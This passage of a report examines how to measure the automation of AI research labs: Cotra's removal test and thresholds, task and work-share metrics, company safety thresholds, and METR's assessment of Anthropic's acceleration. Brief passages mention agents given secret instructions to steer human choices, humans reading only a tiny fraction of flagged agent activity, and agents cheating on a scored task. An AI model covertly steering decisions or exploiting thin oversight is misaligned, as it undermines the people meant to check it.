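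| Work | How a group can divide it | How it can check the result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Separate approaches, one per agent | An automatic score within hours | Chose the problem, scoring and directions; caught cheating |
| Navier–Stokes | Separate versions and approaches | A computer checks the proof | Chose problems, moved agents, passed on insights |
| Enzyme search | Separate parts of a database | Easy for the DNA pattern, slow for its function | Gave "high-level direction"; do all laboratory work |
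| Sparse-attention decision | Hard to divide, because one choice affects the whole model | A large training run, and months of use | Make the decision |

One can test how easily a task divides by imagining a huge team of people who each work on it for a few days, leave notes and never return. Such a team could search a DNA database. It could probably also improve a training method that is scored automatically, because each person could try one change and keep it if the score rose. Agents may do well at this sort of work without anything like the competence of Hutchins's crew.

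Navier–Stokes fits the test less well. The proof depends on very large quantities that have to cancel precisely, so changing one part can ruin the others, and it is hard to imagine thousands of short-term visitors assembling it from notes. The result is real evidence that AI can complete difficult work that does not divide neatly into parts, whether the credit belongs to the group or to a few of its agents. But the proof was easy to check. Lean did the checking that crew members do for one another on a ship, and it would have rejected a false step even if every agent had believed it.

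A lab has no tool that can check most of its decisions the way Lean checks proofs. Wen and colleagues note that a method for a production model also has to run efficiently on the lab's hardware and fit its existing systems, and these goals are hard to turn into a score. They expect the main bottleneck in research like theirs to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. This fits a pattern that Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie," in which AI takes over some of the work and people find that further progress needs new contributions that AI cannot yet make. In that case, research might speed up a great deal and still depend on people. AI might also learn to design the measures, but somebody would then have to judge whether they were good.

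The three projects also avoided the conflicts that Nelson and Winter's truces settle. OpenAI's staff took agents off other mathematical problems when Navier–Stokes looked more promising. In a lab without people, a group of agents would have to give up its chips to another group, or some agent would need the authority to take them. Copies of one model, all trained to help the company, might do this more easily than human teams. They might also agree too quickly and abandon a good project because they all misjudged it in the same way.

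## How could one tell that a whole lab had been automated?

The most direct test would be to remove the people and see how much progress slowed. Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. In a year without those staff, the company would have to make more than nine months' worth of its usual progress.

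Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary. She wanted a precise definition because changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

Her test sets a lower bar than whole-lab automation, since managers and executives keep their jobs and could still approve every training run. It also concerns what would happen if the staff left, so a lab could pass it while all its researchers still worked there.

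### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In every major sector of the economy, Cotra writes, removing the people has always cost 100% of output. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand still and everyone would starve. She defines three thresholds at which this would change. They depend on two quantities:

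H = share of output lost if the people go

M = share of output lost if the machines go

| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | H < 100% | Machines alone can produce something, however slowly |
| Parity | H < M | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | H < 0 | Output would rise if the people left |

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. If the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, computers alone do far better than teams of people and computers. A person can still draw against a computer by playing whatever another computer recommends, but that person contributes nothing.

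Parity implies adequacy. At parity, losing the people would reduce output by less than losing the machines would. Losing the machines can reduce output by at most 100%, so losing the people must reduce it by less than 100%. The machines can therefore produce something by themselves, as adequacy requires.

H and M need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra thinks farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machines, but they would lose all of it without people, so farming has not even reached adequacy. Similarly, if a researcher reports that her lab could no longer work without AI, she has described a high M, but the lab might be equally unable to work without its people.

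A progress multiplier also measures only M:

M = 1 − (1 ÷ multiplier)

If AI makes research five times as fast, removing the AI would reduce the pace by 80%, and with a 25-fold speedup, the reduction would be 96%. In either case, the lab might still stop completely if its people left. A forecast of large speedups therefore needs a separate argument to show that the lab could run without people.

Cotra places her 25% test somewhat beyond parity. That is probably right in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. Suppose a chip shortage limited research so much that people alone could maintain 80% of the lab's pace and AI alone 76%. The lab would pass the 25% test, even though losing its people would slow it more than losing its AI.

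When she proposed the thresholds, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected agents left alone to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. This would be hard to test, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

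These guesses concern research only. Cotra applies the same thresholds separately to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI, and she expects production to reach them later. A lab that had reached supremacy in research could therefore still depend on people at other companies.

### Where the automated coder fits

The automated coder (AC) milestone marks parity with one group of staff, the software engineers. A company with an AC would rather lose those engineers than its coding AI, but in either case it keeps its scientists, infrastructure staff and managers. These people tell the AI what to build and notice when a result looks wrong, and many of them can write code themselves.

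Suppose a lab would slow by 60% if it lost its coding AI and by 30% if it lost its engineers. That lab has an AC. If the scientists also left, the agents might finish the experiments already planned and then have nothing sensible to do. The loss would be 100%, so the lab as a whole would be below adequacy.

The AC definition also refers to what a company would prefer, whereas parity compares only rates of progress. A company might choose to lose its engineers rather than its AI because it would save their salaries, even if losing the engineers slowed research slightly more.

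A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is much closer to Cotra's test because it can replace the researchers as well as the engineers. Like her test, it leaves the managers in place.

### Could a lab run the removal test?

No company is likely to dismiss its technical staff just to test whether agents can run the lab without them. It could send one team on leave for a month and let the team's agents carry on, but the other teams could still answer questions and catch mistakes. Trying out an agent in a single job has the same weakness. A short trial could also be misleading, because the agents could spend the first week following plans that people had made, and the effects of bad decisions might take months to appear.

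A more demanding trial would give a group of agents 5% of the lab's chips and a broad research goal, with no human contact for three months, while a human-led team pursued the same goal with the same number of chips. This would test several roles at once, including choosing experiments. But the agents would begin with tools and ideas that people had recently produced, and 5% of the chips would be too few to test the biggest decision, which is what goes into the next large training run.

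Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest a smaller comparison as one of 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Experimenters would give the same research task to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. Suppose that in a fixed time a mixed team finds ten improvements to a training method, AI alone finds seven and people alone find four:

H = 1 − (7 ÷ 10) = 30%

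M = 1 − (4 ÷ 10) = 60%

AI has reached parity on this task, but Chan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the choice of task. Well-defined work that divides into parallel parts favours AI alone, while long, ambiguous projects favour mixed teams. The skill of the human participants also affects the gap, so a lab could make its AI look better by recruiting less skilled participants.

### Counting tasks

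Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks can be used to track a lab's automation without removing any staff. Economists usually track automation with O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too broad to use for a lab. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything a lab does. Epoch AI's list is much more detailed, and its category for running systems has separate sections for watching training runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping the finished model available to users.

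Each task gets a rating for how much of it current AI automates:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, as with looking things up | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the work, and review of everything |
| 3 | Large parts, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
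| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Averaging ratings across tasks can hide what matters most about a lab, which is whether its research could continue without people. Suppose one lab has 60 tasks, all rated 4, and another has 48 tasks rated 5 and 12 rated 0. Both average 4. In the first lab, people approve everything, but AI might manage without them, with more mistakes. In the second, people no longer take part in most of the work, but research would stop without them if even one of the remaining 12 tasks is essential.

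The share of tasks that AI has automated also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI splits a task when AI might automate its parts at very different times, and it divides tasks that need research taste especially finely because experts disagree about them. The finer division makes the list more informative, but it also gives those tasks more weight in any total. If 30 of 60 tasks are fully automated and someone splits one of the 30 into five, the automated share rises from 50% to 53% even though nothing in the lab has changed.

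Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks AI must automate to set off a rapid takeoff. AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and the list would miss that progress. The list is also incomplete as a test of whole-lab automation, because a rating for a task such as interpreting results does not show whether the next team will trust the interpretation.

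### Counting shares of work

A closely related scale has six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Pistillo and colleagues describe AL3, "AI collaborates", in nearly the same words Epoch AI uses for its rating of 3. Anthropic uses the scale to report what share of its research and engineering has reached a given level, rather than to rate individual tasks.

Readers can easily mistake the share of a lab's work at AL3 or higher for the share that AI does alone. At AL3, people still make the decisions and put the pieces together. If all of a lab's work were at AL3, the lab could truthfully report that 100% had reached AL3 or higher, even though all of it would stop without people.

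AI's share of a lab's work can also rise because the total amount of work grows. If people complete 100 pieces of work a week and AI agents add 900 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as extra charts and minor tests, AI leads 90% of the work. But people still do the same 100 pieces, and the lab depends on them as much as ever. To rule this out, a lab would have to report separately on the kinds of work it did before it had AI, or weight each piece by its value, which is hard to judge.

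### Counting money, hours and permissions

Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics use records that a company already keeps. One is the capital share of research spending:

Capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

If a lab spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 90%. The share should rise as AI replaces people, because the lab pays for chips instead of salaries. But Chan and colleagues point out that it could also rise because of larger training runs, wasteful computing or a change in the price of chips. If the lab's computing costs rose by half, its capital share would reach 93% without any automation.

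The measure is also weakest when a lab is almost fully automated. An executive who earns $1 million a year accounts for 0.01% of a $10 billion budget. If every large training run needs her approval, the lab is not fully automated, but her salary would hardly show in the accounts. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This version also covers the chip factories and power plants in Cotra's second set of thresholds.

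Another metric is how researchers divide their hours. Software on their computers would sort their time into primary research, such as designing experiments and writing code, and work with AI, such as giving it instructions and checking its output. A shift from the first kind to the second would be strong evidence of automation in practice. But the software would miss time a researcher spent thinking about a problem on the way home, and it could not measure how much effort an hour of checking took. The percentages also don't reflect the size of the staff, so ten people who spend all their time directing agents would produce the same profile as a thousand.

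Headcount can be a misleading sign of automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, as long as AI needs people for some essential activity. A lab might therefore hire more researchers while automating most of what researchers used to do, and it could pay its last few employees extremely well. Those high salaries would lower the capital share even as automation advanced.

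Two other metrics track authority directly. A company could survey its staff whenever it launched a large training run or divided chips among teams, to find out whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. It could also publish a list of what AI may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Of all 14 metrics, the permission list comes closest to showing who directs the lab, but actual practice can differ from the formal rules. A required approver may click "yes" every time without reading the request, and a team in a hurry may grant exceptions.

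Chan and colleagues admit that all their metrics could miss the most important moment. A lab might automate nearly everything but still depend on people for one activity, such as setting the overall research direction. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, of which five go on decisions. AI does the other 95 days' work 100 times as fast, and there is no wait for chips:

With human decisions: (95 ÷ 100) + 5 ≈ 6 days

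With AI decisions at the same speed: 100 ÷ 100 = 1 day

Automating the last five days takes the project from about 17 times its original speed to 100 times, but looks like a small step on a graph of the automated share, from 95% to 100%. Someone reading the graph could expect too much from the first 95% and too little from the last 5%.

The company itself would collect most of these numbers, and Chan and colleagues note that it might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that independent groups check the results or collect the data themselves.

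### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, split the work into three functions, execution, review and decision-making, and count these instead of tasks, money or hours. In the sparse-attention project, writing the code and running the experiment are execution, and checking them is review. The decisions are whether to study sparse attention and whether to use it in the next large model. Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all of this without people.

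This split is closer to the definition of whole-lab automation than the other measures, because it distinguishes a lab with one human approver from a lab with none. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues judged that decision-making was the function labs had handed over least. People still set the broader research directions, and senior figures such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still gave major approvals.

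The functions are harder to separate inside a real lab. An engineer who debugs her own experiment is executing and reviewing at once, and her decision to stop a run early also affects the direction of the research. Influence can also shift without a formal handover. If agents run all the experiments, summarise them and recommend one option, the executive who approves it may have little choice left, even though the official record shows that a person made the decision.

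The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company can hand over a function before AI is good at it. A reckless lab could give agents full authority tomorrow and fail Cotra's test by a wide margin because its research slowed to a tenth of its former pace. Another lab might be able to pass her test but still keep people in charge out of caution. Evidence of whole-lab automation therefore has to cover both who does the work and how fast the research goes.

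### The units in company safety thresholds

AI companies have their own reason to measure automation, because their safety policies set thresholds of AI ability at which stronger precautions should apply, and several of these concern AI research. Companies want a warning well before people become unnecessary, so they have chosen thresholds that AI can reach while most of the staff remain.

| Threshold | Unit | People who could remain |
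|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: entry-level researcher | One junior job | Everyone in other jobs |
| Anthropic, 2026: substitution | All research scientists and research engineers | Managers and other staff |
| Anthropic, 2026: acceleration | The company's rate of progress | Everyone |
| OpenAI: research assistant | A researcher with added help | Everyone |
| Google DeepMind: research team | One team | The other teams |

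Anthropic separated two levels of research automation in March 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which followed in May, defined the lower level as AI that could do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, and the higher level as a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI improved. Anthropic also set an earlier checkpoint, AI that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy therefore moved from tasks to a job and then to the pace of the whole company, with no stage for automating a staff or a lab.

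The entry-level job was an awkward measure of whole-lab automation because junior researchers work on problems that senior colleagues have chosen. AI could take over the junior work and still depend on those colleagues. The restriction to remote work also removed much of the informal contact through which newcomers learn what a lab needs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold that the company can meet in either of two ways. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

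One test, from Anthropic, is whether its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, the AI could cost up to $5 billion. This resembles Cotra's removal test, but it puts a number on the cost rather than on the loss of speed. Because the test covers everyone in both jobs at once, trials of one job at a time would not be enough to show that a model had passed.

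The other way is acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

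Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

Doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

The measure is now the company's pace, which could double without any employee leaving. In Cotra's terms, if AI caused the whole doubling, M is about 50%, while H could be anything up to 100%.

Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how far apart the two could be. More computing power also drives AI progress, so better software has to make up the whole difference. She estimates that the software would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure fits Redwood Research's estimate that software accounts for two thirds of progress:

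(2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 1) = 2

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, so the lower figure of 2.5 requires about 6 times as much labour (2.5² ≈ 6). Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. These figures are uncertain, but they show that a company could meet the acceleration test only after a very large change in how its people worked, even if none of them had left.

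OpenAI's threshold measures help to individual researchers. As Chan and colleagues quoted it in March 2026, AI reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The fixed year is useful because it keeps the standard from rising as people get used to AI. But the threshold assumes that researchers are still there to be assisted, so reaching it is little evidence of whether OpenAI could do without them.

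Google DeepMind uses the research team as its unit, which is larger than a job but smaller than a lab. A team's work includes some of the hand-overs and mutual checking that a single job leaves out. But a team gets its chips, data and priorities from elsewhere, so AI that could replace one team might not be able to replace all of them together. Chan and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

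### Anthropic meets its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2, which put the company below its acceleration threshold. METR, which also read a private version of the report, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

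*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that in the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

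In Anthropic's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would multiply AI's effective scale by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how to report a figure so close to the threshold.

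In its 2 November prospectus for a planned public share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it, based on her reading of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to state that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

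The policy allows this, since it covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects. The rule is sensible because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would take its precautions late. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

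Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how large an acceleration it expected or when. METR says that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

The announcement also concerned only the acceleration test. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. So Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research while, by its own account, it still needed its researchers.

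## What do figures from AI companies show so far?

In November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. That month, the company also reported that its newest model could not replace its researchers. These facts are compatible because a line of code is a much smaller unit than a job. The figures published in 2026 range from lines of code to the pace of a whole lab, and they are less dramatic for larger units.

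### Code, agents and waiting

Pistillo and colleagues collected many of these figures and took the one on code from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its meaning depends on how much code there is in total. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, starts from another Anthropic figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If AI wrote exactly 90% of that larger total, people would still write nearly as much by hand as before:

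Handwritten code per person: 8 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.8 of the old amount

If AI wrote 99% of the code, the result would be 0.08. "More than 90%" covers both cases, although Kwa thinks people now write very little code by hand.

For larger pieces of work, Anthropic uses the six-level automation scale. *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and engineering, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise and approve the work that AI leads. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, at which people also make the decisions, so at least 64% was at that lower level. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

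People who approve AI-led work may exercise little independent judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence would require knowing how often people would have chosen it anyway.

People also check very little of the agents' activity for dangerous behaviour. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, which is one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, or at most one in a million of all records. Engineers may still read far more of the code for quality.

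In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. That would be enough agents for a lab with 1,000 researchers to meet the superhuman coder milestone, but they might not be fast enough. OpenAI's November report on its research organisation gives a figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Both figures measure the volume of agent work rather than its output, so failed and duplicated work counts towards them.

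Anthropic's *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic* (October 2026) reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nobody kept the agents waiting, a session could finish up to five times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 5

The lab as a whole might gain much less. A high figure could mean that people are overstretched, for example when one engineer answers five agents in turn. It could also mean very little, because someone who works 40 hours a week and never closes a session leaves it unattended for 76% of the week.

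### How much more do people get done?

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI increases their output. According to forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the answers rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters describe the higher figure as the geometric mean of an April 2026 survey, while Kwa describes it as the median for March.

A survey can cover everything employees do, including meetings and planning, but respondents have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI. METR (2026), which runs its own survey on AI use, considers surveys useful alongside other evidence but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted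 one missing answer as negative.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when in fact their tasks took 19% longer. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, their true uplift would be lower:

4 ÷ (1.2 × 1.19) ≈ 2.8

Nobody knows whether the bias carries over to other people and newer models. But a constant bias would not explain the rise, because it would also have inflated the earlier 1.25.

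The main controlled evidence comes from a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). In it, 57 open-source developers worked on more than 800 tasks from their own projects. They described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and then recorded how long it took.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
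| 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 times |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 times |

Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

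Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a speedup of about 1.2 times. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no speedup.

Another problem was that one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not easily say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown since early 2025.

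The survey and the trial measured different things. Anthropic's employees judged their whole output in the spring of 2026, with access to the company's newest models, while the trial timed volunteers doing particular tasks with tools from late 2025.

Kwa tries to avoid both problems by working from the amount of code. He assumes that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly. With a standard economic formula, an eightfold rise in code gives:

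Labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The estimated uplift changes little if coding is harder or easier to substitute for other research work. If the two complement each other, AI might make coding 23 times as fast, but people would then spend only 17% of their time on it, for an uplift of 2.75. If they are close substitutes, people would spend 95% of their time coding, but only 4.2 times as fast, for an uplift of 3.07. The assumed share of researchers' time that coding had taken matters much more. The formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if that share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%.

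AI code may also be longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for this extra length and allowing for AI helping less with important code. His central estimate is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

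In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress by making staff more productive would require about ten times the uplift it was observing, or an uplift of about 40 if the survey's figure of 4 is taken at face value. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this estimate and guessed that an uplift of about 5 would be enough. By November there was an outside estimate of the lab's pace.

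### METR's assessment of Anthropic

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of about two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

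METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
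| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. Overall, METR judges that the rate has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

METR offers two explanations for the lower result of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 could exaggerate the change. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case 1.4 could be too low. The newest internal models also matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

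The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks real-world ability. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the abilities needed for AI research were becoming harder to measure in METR's tests of public models.

A faster lab need not owe its speed to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Applied to the main estimate, the guess gives:

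Added by AI: (1.9 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.72

Pace without that addition: 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18

Speedup from AI: 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times

In Ajeya Cotra's terms, removing the AI would slow Anthropic by about 38%. The true slowdown could be somewhat larger, because the company already had some AI help during the earlier period.

### Was it AI, or a new way of training?

Faster AI progress could also come from new kinds of models rather than from AI agents doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents could do little research then, so they are unlikely to have caused the speedup.

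*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a commentator's running thread of short posts, uses this history to question METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models produced most of the 2024 acceleration, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. On this view, Anthropic may simply have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did.

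The timing gives the argument some support. Claude was still leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, four months after progress sped up. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But AI can speed up research without leading it. Kwa reports that Anthropic's contributors were already merging 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024.

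OpenAI's own pace is a better test of whether agents can greatly speed up a lab. OpenAI also uses agents heavily, so if they can, its progress should have accelerated a second time. nostalgebraist sees no sign of a second acceleration at the frontier. But public scores come from models that companies have chosen to release, and Anthropic's acceleration was much clearer when its internal models were included. An assessment of OpenAI that included its internal models would help show whether its progress has accelerated again.

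### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

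METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public has to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, which METR says is not ideal. The published benchmark analysis still provides some evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused most of the speedup.

METR disclosed several other limits on its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its chips between safety work and improving its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased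 models.

### Most of the code, but less than twice the pace

The gap between AI's share of the work and the lab's gain in speed is large.

| Unit | Figure |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | AI writes more than 90% at Anthropic |
| Pieces of research and engineering | AI leads 26% at Anthropic |
| Working time | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI |
| People | Labour uplift of 4 in Anthropic's survey; about 2.5 in Kwa's estimate |
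| The lab | 1.9 times the earlier pace, with AI contributing a speedup of about 1.6 |

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gap. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI removes 90% of that time, while the rest of their work takes as long as before. With Redwood Research's rough formulas for labour, chips and training runs, the gain shrinks at each step:

Labour: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times

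Software progress: 1.8^0.55 ≈ 1.4 times

All AI progress: (2/3 × 1.4) + 1/3 ≈ 1.3 times

One reading of the figures is therefore that the stages people still control limit the gain. The time Claude spends waiting for human input fits this reading, as does METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. If people are the main constraint, the lab could speed up sharply once AI takes over the stages they control.

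But chips could also explain the gap. In Redwood Research's formula, even a lab with no slow human stages would get much less than ten times the progress from ten times the labour. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders cannot tell whether METR expects people or chips to limit progress more.

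The other reading is that a large gain has come early. AI's estimated contribution of 1.6 is already higher than the 1.3 in the calculation above, which suggests that AI helps with more than coding or that people have found better uses for code that is now easy to produce. By the same formulas, a speedup of 1.6 needs a labour uplift of about 3.2, which is between Kwa's estimate and the staff survey's. It is also much closer to Redwood Research's guess of 5 for a full doubling than to the 40 implied by Anthropic's estimate in April.

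The speedup was also larger than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz considers the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. This comparison depends on METR's estimate of AI's contribution. If a new training method caused most of the change, progress still came sooner than expected, but it would be much weaker evidence of how fast AI can improve AI.

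The two readings are compatible, since people or chips can limit a gain that is still larger than forecasters expected. Neither shows how much of the lab's work could continue without its people. METR's figures imply that Anthropic would lose about 38% of its pace without the AI's contribution. No company has published an estimate of the loss if the researchers left. That loss could still be close to 100%, because no measured part of Anthropic's research is fully autonomous.

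## How do speedup estimates change when the lab is the unit?

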